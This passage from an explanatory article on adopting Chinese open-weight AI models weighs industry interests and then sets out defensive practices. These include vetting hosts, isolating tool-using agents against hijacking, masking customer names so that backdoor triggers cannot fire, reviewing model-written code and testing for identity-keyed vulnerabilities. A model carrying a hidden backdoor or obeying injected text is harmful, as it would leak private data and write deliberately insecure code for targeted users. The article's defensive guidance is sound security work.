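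Chip makers have the opposite interest. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever trained it, and free weights create more customers who need their own machines. In a January letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted Nvidia as saying that its relationship with DeepSeek was meant "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel". In this flywheel, better free models lead to more use of AI, which leads to more chip sales.

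Companies that build applications and their investors want low prices. AI bills have become a problem even for large companies. Wright reports that Accenture, a consulting firm that had pressed senior staff to use AI, later told many employees to spend no more than $29 a month on Claude. A startup with a thin margin might not survive a rule that quadrupled its model costs.

These companies made their case in the open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many others signed in July 2026. Microsoft has mixed interests because it rents out computers to run open models and also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Meta has released open models. The long list of signatories shows that interest in free weights is broad, but it provides little evidence about whether Chinese weights are safe.

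Amodei doubts that openness offers much in AI, and called it a "red herring" in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Programmers can read open-source software and improve it piece by piece, but nobody can read weights that way. Large models also cost a lot to run, so they are never really free. In Amodei's view, all that matters about a rival's model is how good it is.

People build on one another's weights, as Anysphere did with Kimi, although Amodei is right that weights are not readable. Hugging Face also needed a model that no provider could restrict. Self-hosting lets a company keep its text private from everyone, including Anthropic.

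Some of the companies that reported problems with Chinese models, such as Booz Allen, Hirundo and Cohere, have something to sell too. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, but claims that others can check, such as Hirundo's working exploits, deserve more weight than warnings that rely on the speaker's reputation.

### What a careful adopter can do

Whatever governments decide, a company can prevent the most likely kind of leak by choosing a safe host. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, but its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app because of where the data goes. A company that rents a Chinese model should get a written promise that the host runs the weights itself, doesn't forward requests and doesn't keep the text longer than necessary. It should also ask its software suppliers about these points,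 because a contract with a safe host doesn't protect customers' messages if a supplier's chatbot sends them to China.

When a model can use tools, isolating it matters more than which company made it. The programmer Simon Willison warns against giving one agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages out, because an attacker needs all three to steal data through a hijacked agent. The engineer in Milan could let one agent read incoming mail without access to any source code, and let another work on the code without internet access. Mullin's order recommends that agencies take similar precautions while they remove DeepSeek, by monitoring traffic in and out, keeping better logs and flagging unusual activity. These steps work equally well against a backdoor, a hijacking and an odd habit like the one Cohere saw in Qwen, so a company doesn't have to decide which of them it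 fears.

Self-hosters also have to replace the developer's filters. Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek runs tests without those filters on every model it plans to release openly, checking for risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Those tests address misuse and runaway behaviour. They don't show whether DeepSeek planted anything in a model, and adopters could hardly rely on DeepSeek to check for that.

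An adopter can guard against a backdoor or politically slanted code by hiding who the customer is. A small program between the staff and the model can replace identifying text, such as a bank's name or the phrase "US defence contractor", with "Customer A" before each request and restore it afterwards. This keeps triggers based on that text from reaching the model. The program is easy to set up, but it may miss names in file names, web addresses or old comments in the code, and it does nothing about a trigger based on a date or a style of writing.

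The adopter should treat code written by the model like the work of a capable but unvetted contractor. Automatic scanners are useful, but Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that they miss many real vulnerabilities. People should review the parts that handle logins, payments and secrets, whichever model wrote them. A model from another developer can help with the review, as long as it isn't a renamed descendant of the model that wrote the code.

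A company with enough staff can also run its own version of the CrowdStrike and Hirundo experiments. It would ask the model for the same programs, using the company's real name in some requests and a neutral name in others, then try to break into both sets and compare the results. Results from a handful of tests would mostly reflect chance, so the company would need several hundred programs for each name, which makes sense for a bank but not for a shop.

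To make all of this easier to repeat, a company should record each model's version, the digital fingerprint of its files, its parent model, its licence, its host and the products that use it. If a researcher announces a backdoor in some version of Qwen, the bank in Ohio can then find out within an hour whether it has that version, instead of spending weeks asking suppliers.

The same records make a company less dependent on one developer. A company that keeps its own test questions and fine-tuning examples can use them to train and check a replacement, and it can send a small share of its requests to a second developer's model to make sure the replacement would work. This costs a little every month, but it lets the company leave Alibaba or OpenAI when it wants to and know beforehand roughly what leaving would cost.
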